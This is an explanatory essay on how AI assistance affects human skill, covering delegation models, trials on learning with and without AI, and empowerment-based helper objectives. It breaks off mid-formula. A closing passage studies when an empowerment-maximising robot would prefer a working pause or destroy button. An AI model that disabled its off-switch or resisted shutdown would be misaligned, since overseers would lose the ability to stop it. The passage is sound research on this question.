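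Constant help can also take away the errors that people learn from. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Assistance Systems to Bring Motor Learning Principles* describes how errors trigger motor adaptation, as when people adjust a step, a grip or a reach after it goes wrong. A robot that holds the limb firmly on the right path prevents both the error and the adjustment. According to the more general *guidance hypothesis* in motor learning research, guidance improves performance during practice, but constant guidance can leave people worse at the task without it, because they rely on the guidance instead of learning to detect and correct their own errors.

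In the invented model, someone working alone sees an error of 0.2, and someone working with the f = 0.99 robot sees an error of 0.04. Even if the second person is determined to learn, they have a fifth as much error to learn from. The treadmill experiment can't separate the effect of smaller errors from slacking, because the slow-to-relax robot removed both the errors and the need for effort.

People don't need large errors to learn. The walkers whose help faded to zero made only small errors from the start, yet they learned to counter the full push. They seem to have learned because they eventually met the full push themselves. Emken and colleagues note that people probably adapt more slowly with this kind of help than without it. They suggest that where mistakes are safe, having the robot make errors larger might work better.

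### When the person decides how much to hand over

A rehabilitation robot sets the amount of help, and the patient adapts to it. With a chatbot, the person decides what to hand over, and nothing fades unless they choose to use it less. Huang and Vishnoi built their model for this case. It follows two quantities, the person's skill θ and the share of tasks p that they delegate to the AI, both between 0 and 1. The AI has a fixed skill, a. The quantities change at these rates:

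dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do themselves, and learns more when there is more left to learn. They forget when they delegate tasks, and Δ sets how strongly. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is how badly the person does alone and (1 − a)² is how badly the AI does. Delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the person does better, at a speed set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1, and make them change slowly near either end.

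Suppose two people both have a skill of 0.4, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and Δ and κ have Huang and Vishnoi's default values of 2 and 3. The first person starts by delegating 15% of their tasks and the second 35%. The AI is better than either of them, so both begin to delegate more. The first person still practises enough to overtake the AI soon afterwards. Their own work then looks better, so they delegate less and less and approach full skill. The second person's skill rises only to about 0.41 before falling. The AI's work always looks better to them, so they end up delegating every task and losing all their skill.

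The boundary between these two fates is a curve. Someone who is exactly as skilled as the AI is on it when they delegate this share of their tasks:

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

With an AI skill of 0.5, the share is a third. Less skilled people can safely delegate no more than that, and often less, so beginners are the most vulnerable. With an AI skill of 0.9, the share drops to about 5%. Taken literally, this means that an expert as skilled as that AI who delegates 6% of their work will eventually lose all their skill. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to trust the general pattern the model predicts more than its exact numbers.

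Delegation is hard to reverse in the model because p falls only while the person outperforms the AI. Someone whose skill has dropped below the AI's would have to practise for some time while their own work looks worse than the AI's. Without AI, a person with a skill of 0.4 takes about 0.7 units of the model's time to reach 0.5, while a person whose skill has fallen to 0.1 takes about 3.1, more than four times as long. A mild limit on delegation could move someone across the boundary early on, but the limit would have to be much stricter later.

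The harm is hard to see in early results. Huang and Vishnoi proved that someone who starts out worse than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have done without it, at the latest when they would have caught up with the AI on their own. For a person starting at 0.4, that limit is 0.7 units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5 and about 11 if it is 0.9, so the person could look better off for up to 15 times as long with the stronger AI.

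Huang and Vishnoi also allow for people misjudging the AI. Overrating it makes the low-skill outcome more likely, and underrating it makes that outcome less likely. By the same logic, people who take credit for the AI's work might delegate less, because they overestimate their own ability. The drone pilot learns a bad habit from this mistake, but it could protect someone who is deciding how much to delegate, at least until they have to do the work themselves.

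All of this depends on uncalibrated assumptions, including that an unused skill fades towards zero. Huang and Vishnoi chose the factor θ(1 − θ) partly for mathematical convenience and say that it isn't a claim about how humans learn. The treadmill study's forgetting factor of 0.76 did come from people's steps, but it describes a leg over a few minutes and can't be applied to someone's essays over a few years.

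Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from reading the AI's output, people in the bad outcome ended up with some skill instead of none, but they still delegated everything. Two stable outcomes also appeared when Huang and Vishnoi used other measures of performance or several skills instead of one. The assumption that people delegate according to results matters more. If people delegate a fixed share, because of a habit or a rule, there is only one stable level of skill and no tipping point.

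Researchers could test the model by having people do randomly chosen tasks alone, to measure their skill, and counting how many of the remaining tasks they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi describe such a procedure but illustrate it with synthetic data. They cite experiments in which people did better with an AI assistant and worse once it was gone, but a single drop after the help stops is equally consistent with slacking, failing to notice errors and losing skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep testing people without the AI long enough to see whether they recover.

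## What experiments find when AI help is taken away

Suppose a student practises algebra with an AI helper for a week and then takes a test without it. She scores 60%, while classmates who never had the helper score 70%. She may have forgotten algebra she used to know, or she may never have learned it because the helper did the practice problems. She may also know it well enough but not feel like trying, or she may need a few questions to adjust to suddenly working without the helper. A teacher would respond differently to each of these, but can't tell from the scores alone which one happened.

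### Ten minutes with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In each trial, one group worked on problems with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked alone. Everyone then did three more problems without the AI. Sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes, so the AI group had access to it for roughly ten minutes. In the fraction trials, the AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

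The first trial gave 15 fraction problems to 354 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The people with AI did better on the first 12 problems. On the last three, without AI, they solved 57%, while the control group solved 74%. The difference was 0.45 times the typical spread of individual scores, a measure called Cohen's d, for which researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The AI group also skipped 20% of these problems, against 11% in the control group. Liu and colleagues use skipping as their measure of giving up because wrong answers carried no penalty. But right answers brought no reward either, so people could also have skipped problems to finish quickly and collect the fee.

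Much of the gap in scores may come from who stayed in the sample. The researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Solving three was far easier with an AI that gave out answers, and only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group were removed, compared with 43 of the 163 in the control group. If those 43 averaged about 10% on the last three problems, including them would lower the control group's average to 57%, the same as the AI group's. People who can't solve three fraction problems out of 12 might well score that low.

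Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and fix it in their second trial. All 667 participants did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used those to decide whom to remove. Each group then lost about one person in eight. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77% (d = 0.20). If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Still, the gap is about a third of the earlier one, and amounts to one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

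The second trial also partly addressed the disruption problem. The control group had a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and it disappeared before the test as the AI did. So losing something from the screen doesn't by itself explain the gap, although people presumably miss ChatGPT more than three solutions they have already seen. The instructions also warned that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, so its removal wasn't a complete surprise.

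The groups also received different instructions, and this difference is harder to dismiss. The control group was encouraged to use pen and paper and to take their time, while the AI group was encouraged to use the AI. Some of the control group's advantage on the last three problems could come from having paper at hand and being less hurried from the start.

In the third trial, 201 people answered reading questions of the kind used in American college admissions tests. They did five with or without the AI, then three without it. Among the 168 people left after exclusions, the AI group got 76% of the last three right and the control group got 89% (d = 0.42). The AI group also skipped more (8% versus 1%). The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. This is the paper's best evidence that AI help makes people give up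 sooner. The difference in skipping was significant in two of the three trials, but one of those was the first, which had a lopsided sample.

Giving up can't explain the whole gap in scores. Skipped problems count as wrong, so more skipping lowers a group's score. In the second trial, the AI group's skip rate was 3 percentage points higher than the control group's, and its solve rate was 6 points lower. Even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped, half the gap would remain. In the other two trials, almost the same proportion would remain. People in the AI group also got more problems wrong when they did try, though some may not have tried very hard.

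### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Group | People | Last three problems solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Mainly asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

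The people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and nearly all the harm seems to fall on those who asked for answers. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who ignored the AI worked through the problems alone, like the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. They must have been better at fractions, keener, or, in such a small group, lucky, though the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal a significant difference. A similar hidden difference could separate people who ask for hints from people who ask for answers, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. Liu and colleagues also caution that the comparison doesn't establish a cause.

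The people who asked for answers also scored 11 points lower on the last three problems than on the easy ones at the start. It seems more likely that they missed out on practice than that they forgot how to add fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. The easy problems took one step each, while one of the last three took two steps and another took three. The control group's scores stayed level although the problems got harder, probably because they had practiced on 11 problems. One of the last three had even appeared during that practice, so the control group had already worked through it, while people in the AI group may only have copied the answer.

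### When the AI does the practice

A school is a better place to study missed practice, because students are there to learn new things. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two helpers built on the AI model GPT-4 in high-school mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, they divided nearly 1,000 students in Turkey into three groups for practice sessions. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The students took an exam without help at the end of the same session.

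*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the study's preprint, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. If the control group had solved 40 out of 100 practice problems, the GPT Base group would have solved about 59 and the GPT Tutor group about 91. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, or about 33 if the control group scored 40. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

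Students who practiced with GPT Base did worse on the exam than those with a textbook. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but mostly just avoided making exam results worse. A developer who saw only the practice scores would rank the two helpers correctly but would expect both to be good for students.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. Their experiment is stronger evidence on hints than the fraction trial because students didn't choose which version they used, so the more motivated ones couldn't all pick the tutor. But GPT Tutor combined hints with teachers' input about the lesson, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of that input.

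Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 mostly junior software engineers in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The engineers had all used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but they didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several tasks at once. They each built two features with Trio, and half the engineers had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. A few minutes later, they took a quiz they knew was coming.

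The engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, a large effect (d = 0.74). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The 17% drop in the Turkish exam is relative to the control group's score, so the engineers' relative loss was larger. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

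None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so the lower scores of those who used AI can't reflect lost skill. The simplest explanation is that they never developed the skill. The biggest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, so they had practised what those questions tested. This fits the idea from motor learning research that help can do harm by removing the errors people learn from.

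Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into small groups by how they used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it heavily to write code or fix errors, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Their groups averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. Two of these 12 let the AI write their code, much as the heaviest users did, but then asked it questions until they understood the code. The groups have only two to seven members each, and nobody assigned people to them, so the comparison has the same problem as the one with the hint-seekers in the fraction trial.

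### Nineteen endoscopists

Experienced professionals have far more skill to lose. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to spot adenomas. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists.

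In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points. According to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the real drop could be slight or more than a third of the original rate. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI arrived.

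The researchers didn't randomise this comparison. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it. This stopped doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients, but it doesn't make the patients seen after the AI arrived comparable with those seen before. Even with the AI switched on, detection wasn't significantly better than before it arrived. The AI may have been of little use, or something else may have changed as well. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, for example, or the clinics were busier, then the AI didn't cause the whole drop.

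The drop was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this surprised them, and took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance could also explain it. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably been a bit lucky, so its rate will tend to fall in the next three months anyway. Detection rates from several earlier years would show whether the high-scoring centres were really better.

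Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost skill. They kept doing some colonoscopies without it, so they were hardly out of practice. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and thought they might partly reflect overreliance on AI. If the endoscopists had only stopped looking carefully, a reminder might be enough, but they would need retraining if they could no longer recognise an adenoma.

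### AI tutors that raise scores

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. One week, half the students learned about surface tension from the tutor at home, while the others studied it in class by working on problems with an instructor's guidance. The next week they swapped and studied fluid flow. Everyone took a test before and after each lesson.

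The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so students gained more than twice as much from the tutor. They also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes against about 60 in class. After adjusting for earlier test results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimate the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations. They think the true figure is higher, because some students did so well that the test couldn't measure their full gain. The 2025 published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, says more cautiously that students learned "significantly more in less time".

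Dropout may also have affected the result. The preprint compares 174 scores from after the class with only 142 from after the AI lesson. If less motivated students were more likely to drop out of the AI lesson, which they did at home, the average score after it would be too high. The adjustment for earlier results should remove some of this bias, and the missing scores are unlikely to explain such a big difference.

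The tutor was very different from a chatbot that hands over answers. Kestin and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions into its instructions to keep its explanations accurate, and their software took students through each problem one part at a time. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, the tutor was also instructed to encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed the answer. Kestin and colleagues warn against using AI where students are likely to use it to avoid thinking.

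These results are consistent with the fraction trials because the control groups did different things. Liu and colleagues compared AI help to practising something people had already learned at school, and copying an answer is a poor substitute for practice. Kestin and colleagues compared AI help to a class on a new topic, where a patient tutor that lets students go at their own pace has advantages. Neither team measured whether students become worse at learning without a tutor. Someone can understand surface tension well after an AI lesson and still be unable to get through the next chapter of the textbook alone.

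Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two more randomised trials in which AI improved results in live, chat-based mathematics tutoring. In one, with 165 students aged 13 to 15, human tutors checked the AI's replies and could edit them before students saw them, so the improvement can't be credited to the AI alone. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four small studies of surgical training and found, with low certainty, that skills were slightly better after AI tutoring than after expert teaching.

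Help that isn't designed to teach can also be harmless. In an earlier experiment, *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny and colleagues had people play a game that required a series of quick decisions, with AI help at different points. The help improved their play while they had it, and the researchers found no loss of skill afterwards. Players who keep making the moves themselves may get enough practice to maintain their skill, even with an AI advising them.

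### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the four explanations for a low score makes a different prediction about what would happen if researchers went on testing people.

| Explanation | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | People do worse than they did before the AI on equally hard problems, even after a warm-up and with money at stake |
| Skill never formed | People do about as well as before, but those who practised alone have overtaken them |
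| Less willingness to try | The gap shrinks when correct answers earn money |
| Disruption | The gap shrinks after the first few problems |

A single trial could check all of these. It would begin with an unaided test as hard as the final one. The researchers would then randomly assign people to practise with AI, practise alone or spend the time on something unrelated, such as watching cooking videos. The trials by Liu and colleagues didn't include this third group. If the AI group does no worse on the final test than the third group, the AI has only taken the place of practice. If the AI group does worse, using AI has also harmed people's ability to do the task unaided.

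In the final test, the researchers would pay a random half of each group for correct answers. The test would need perhaps 12 problems instead of three, so that a gap caused by disruption would have time to close. A second test a week later would show whether the gap had lasted. To check whether hints are better than answers, the researchers would also have to randomize who gets which, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two helpers.

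Such a trial would have to be large. In the second fraction trial, the gap was only d = 0.20. If paying people for correct answers closed that gap completely, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups (with or without AI, and with or without pay) to have the customary 80% chance of detecting it. That is over 3,100 people, more than five times the 585 whose results Liu and colleagues analysed. If payment closed only half the gap, detecting the effect would take four times as many people. The trial could be smaller if it used a helper with a larger effect.

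Ordinary school records are cheaper than experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. The paper points out that exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. Many students did worse in exams than on homework before chatbots existed. The pilot also had too few students to detect any plausible difference between people who used AI in different ways.

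### Beyond the first hour

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of their using the AI. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects they found would last a few hours or grow with daily use, and a fifteen-minute experiment is too short to show either. If the whole six-point gap from the second fraction trial disappeared overnight, a year of daily AI use would do no lasting harm. But if just 1% of each day's gap remained and accumulated, the gap would reach about 22 points after a year.

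Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the harm might build up. People who are used to getting answers in seconds may start to find ordinary work unbearably slow, and so turn to the AI more often. People who rarely work without AI don't find out what they're capable of, so they may give up too early. Both are plausible, but the trials tested neither. The harm could also shrink with time. Anthropic leaves open whether engineers would catch up as they become more fluent with the tools, and whether a quiz taken straight after a task predicts long-term skill.

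Some evidence covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting drop in performance. The endoscopy study followed doctors for months but had no comparison group that never got the AI. Neither study can show the effects of using AI every day for five years.

AI helpers are also changing. The software engineers used an assistant that answered questions in a sidebar. Anthropic expects newer tools such as Claude Code, which can do much more of a programming job unsupervised, to have a stronger effect on skills. By the end of a five-year trial, people will be using helpers that nobody had when it began. The researchers would also need a control group willing to go five years without AI, and anyone who agreed to that would probably be unusual in other ways.

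## Rewarding a person's control over the world

If developers reward a helper for success, either they have to know what counts as success or the helper has to guess. Some researchers avoid this by rewarding the helper for *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A helper trained this way should give the person more options without needing to know which one they want. It should also have no reason to push them toward any particular option, so empowerment looks like a promising way to prevent dependence.

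### Counting control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits settle a choice among four, and three bits settle a choice among eight. Suppose a person in a corridor can walk into any of eight rooms. Anyone who knows which door the person chose also knows where they end up, so the choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the future. If all eight doors opened into the same hall, the choice would carry 0 bits.

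Du and colleagues give the general formula for the empowerment of a state s:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is the state of the world after them. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. I is the *mutual information* between actions and outcome, which is the uncertainty about the final state before anyone knows the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once they do. "Max" means the largest value of I across every way of choosing the actions at random, whether or not the person behaves that way.

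Unreliable actions carry less information. If an unsteady person ends up in one of the seven wrong rooms one time in ten, their empowerment drops from 3 bits to about 2.25. Duplicate options don't increase empowerment. In Du and colleagues' example of a robot that operates doors, one of the four doors is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening two well-chosen doors gives the person as much control as opening all four.

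### Clearing the way to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues train a robot with this reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the robot's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The person heads straight for a goal but can't move the blocks, while the robot can move them but doesn't know the goal. For comparison, other robots inferred the goal from the person's movements. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

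| Robot | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, which could be any square | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% (3.30) | 92% (4.51) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (4.80) | 100% (5.24) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.10) |

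The goal-inferring robots failed when they put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped next to it and waited, which gave the robot no new information, so neither of them moved again. Rewarding empowerment avoids this because a block beside the person reduces the number of places they can reach. The extra steps arise because the robot frees the person's movement in general instead of towards their goal. The averages somewhat overstate the gap in steps because they leave out trials in which the person never reached the goal.

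Du and colleagues also had real people steer a simulated lunar lander. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of states the system could end up in. The helper learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

Moving blocks on the grid and stabilising the lander both increase a person's control while the helper is there. Only moving the blocks leaves the person with more control afterwards, because the blocks stay where the robot leaves them, like the objects in the blocked hallway. The lander stays stable only while something keeps correcting it.

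### Control as people actually use it

Counting everything a person could possibly do is hard in a complicated world, and most of it is of no interest to them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore replaces the maximum with *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry given how the person and the robot really behave:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

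Here π_H and π_R are the person's and the robot's policies, aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. With γ = 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps later on average. The sum rewards the robot for control the person will have later as well as control they have now.

In the corridor, someone who visits all eight rooms equally often still has 3 bits. Someone who goes to the kitchen half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven rooms has about 2.4 bits. Someone who always goes to the kitchen has 0 bits, even though they could go to any room, because their choice is completely predictable.

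The robot can estimate all this by training two predictive models. One learns how likely each later state is given the present state and the person's action, and the other learns this from the present state alone. The robot earns reward when knowing the action makes the later state easier to predict. For example, if the action raises the probability of reaching the kitchen from one in eight to certainty, the reward is 3 bits.

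The paper tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a simulated player trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 5 with the method from Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the helper waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A helper rewarded for finished soups might well have filled the fuller pot instead.

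The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward. For γ close enough to 1:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the reward the person receives, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constant e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. If β is 5, an effective empowerment of 0.5 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.38, and an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.54.

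The proof assumes that the person chooses actions by a standard formula for noisy but sensible choice, that every state is reachable in the long run, and that every pattern of likes and dislikes across the states is equally probable beforehand. The last assumption is the least realistic, because people care a great deal about a few outcomes, such as whether dinner is burnt, and hardly at all about others, such as which of two identical plates it's on.

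Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum reward. A less empowering helper could have a lower guaranteed minimum and still lead to more reward for the person. J is also the person's reward while the robot is running, so the theorem links empowerment to assisted performance and guarantees nothing about how the person does without the robot.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

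A coding assistant often starts well but then makes choices that the programmer has to find and undo. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used empowerment to teach an assistant when to stop. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant should type that part and leave the decisions to the programmer.

They prepare the training examples as follows:

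1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely it thinks the next token is, then the next two, the next three and so on. A token is a word or a piece of one.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the developer sets.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

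Suppose each token is 90% likely. With η = 0.32, the total probability has to stay above about 80%, so the assistant learns to write two tokens. With η = 4, it has to stay above about 6%, and the assistant learns to write 26.

Uncertainty is linked mathematically to empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the action itself. Predictable text therefore gives its writer little control. But unpredictable text can be unimportant too. An arbitrary variable name is hard to guess, so the assistant might stop there just as it would at a choice between two algorithms.

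Ellis and colleagues first tried the assistant with a language model playing the programmer. On average, the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was nearly three times as high as with an assistant trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. They then recruited 18 people, who each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the new assistant, and the other was an untrained version of the same model that could write at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

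| Measure | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. If participants were equally likely to prefer either assistant, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The study used η = 4 because people in a pilot had liked it. The simulation used a much stricter η = 0.32, so the participants didn't test the cautious assistant that did well there.

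This is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves more to them. But the study can't show whether the assistant makes them better or worse at programming, because everyone worked alone first and nobody worked alone again afterwards. A second unaided test would also have needed a comparison group, since people usually get better at a problem after spending an hour on it.

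One of the paper's own measures even favours handing over the typing. For the simulation, Ellis and colleagues score each correct program as:

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who writes a correct 200-token program alone scores 0.90, while one who only reads and accepts the same program from an assistant scores 0.98. The formula behind these scores is used to compare assistants, not to train them, and it is a reasonable measure of effort saved. But an exercise is meant to make a student do some of that work.

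The training method has a similar problem with beginners. It uses a language model to judge which code is predictable, but code that the model predicts easily may be new to the person. For example, a student may still be learning to open a file and read it line by line, which is boilerplate to a professional. A better model can also usually predict longer stretches of code, so the same threshold would leave the programmer less to write.

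### Three ways to reach eight rooms

Whether empowerment prevents dependence can be checked in the corridor with eight rooms, by adding a robot that can carry people.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | If the robot breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries the person to whichever room they name | 3 bits | The person can't reach any room |
| The robot chooses a room and carries the person there | 0 bits | The person can't reach any room |
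| The person walks to whichever room they like | 3 bits | Nothing changes |

Empowerment fixes one failure of a success reward. Suppose a person wants to go to the kitchen, and a robot guesses this and carries them there without asking. The robot earns the full success reward, but it earns no empowerment reward if it would have gone to the kitchen whatever the person did. Empowerment therefore protects part of the person's autonomy, because the robot is rewarded only if the person's choices make a difference.

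But the person who gets carried on command scores the same as the person who walks, because the formulas measure how well an action predicts the outcome, not how much of the work the action does. Even a glance at a door carries 3 bits if the robot always acts on it.

The reward can even favour carrying a person over letting them walk. An unsteady person who walks to the wrong room one time in ten has 2.25 bits, and a robot that never makes a mistake can raise this to 3 by carrying them. A slow walker who can reach only two rooms in the time the calculation covers has 1 bit, and carrying raises this to 3 as well. If the robot in the blocked hallway could either clear the path or carry the person on command, the reward would favour carrying anyone who walks more slowly or less reliably than the robot. As with a success reward, a more capable robot has a stronger incentive to do the task itself.

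The cause is clearest in the formula for effective empowerment, which includes the robot's policy, π_R. This formula calculates what the person's actions lead to while the robot responds to them, and a robot that obeys commands turns every command into a powerful action. The formula from Du and colleagues is less clear because it doesn't specify what the robot does in the futures used in the calculation. If the robot stood still in those futures, the person who needs carrying would have 0 bits, and the robot would earn reward only for lasting changes such as moving a block. Measuring control with the helper switched off would distinguish between the two people with 3 bits.

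None of these formulas has a term for how help changes a person's skill. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares its helper to a good parent, who gives a child the power to make decisions instead of dictating the best outcome. Good parents also teach, often by letting a child struggle with something the parent could do faster.

Adding a term for skill wouldn't be enough to make the robot teach. Suppose a person can walk to two of the rooms and could learn to reach all eight by practising on ten trips. They have 1 bit of control on each practice trip, compared with 3 when the robot carries them, so practising loses 20 bits in total. Afterwards they have 3 bits on every trip, the same as if the robot carried them. As with the wardrobes, a helper that is always there never makes up the loss.

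### When people come to rely on the robot

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace information with the ability to achieve goals. For each goal g a person might have, their robot calculates C, roughly the probability that the person would achieve it, with later success counting for less. It then combines the goals into the person's power, again in bits:

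I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Someone who can reliably reach whichever of eight rooms they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as before. If the robot always takes them to the same room, they have 0 bits. If it takes them to a random room, they have −3 bits, because they can't count on reaching any particular room.

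The measure has some advantages over counting information. It allows for people who make mistakes, so the robot would offer fewer options to someone confused by a long list, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. For example, if a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and each step of waiting loses them 1%, the robot would ask once more before obeying.

But this measure has the same problem with the eight rooms, because C is an average over what the robot will do. Suppose each step of waiting reduces the value of reaching a room by 10%, the robot can carry the person to any room in one step, and the person needs three steps to walk there. Then C is 0.9 and their power is 2.7 bits when the robot carries them, compared with about 0.73 and 2.1 bits when they walk, so a robot maximizing their power would carry them.

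Heitzig and Potham's one formal result on reliance is about switching the robot off. The robot can decide whether two buttons work, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person another choice, which counts as an extra bit of power. But if they press it, they lose the robot's help. When the person has a lot of power either way, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons at all only if:

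p × γ × d < 1

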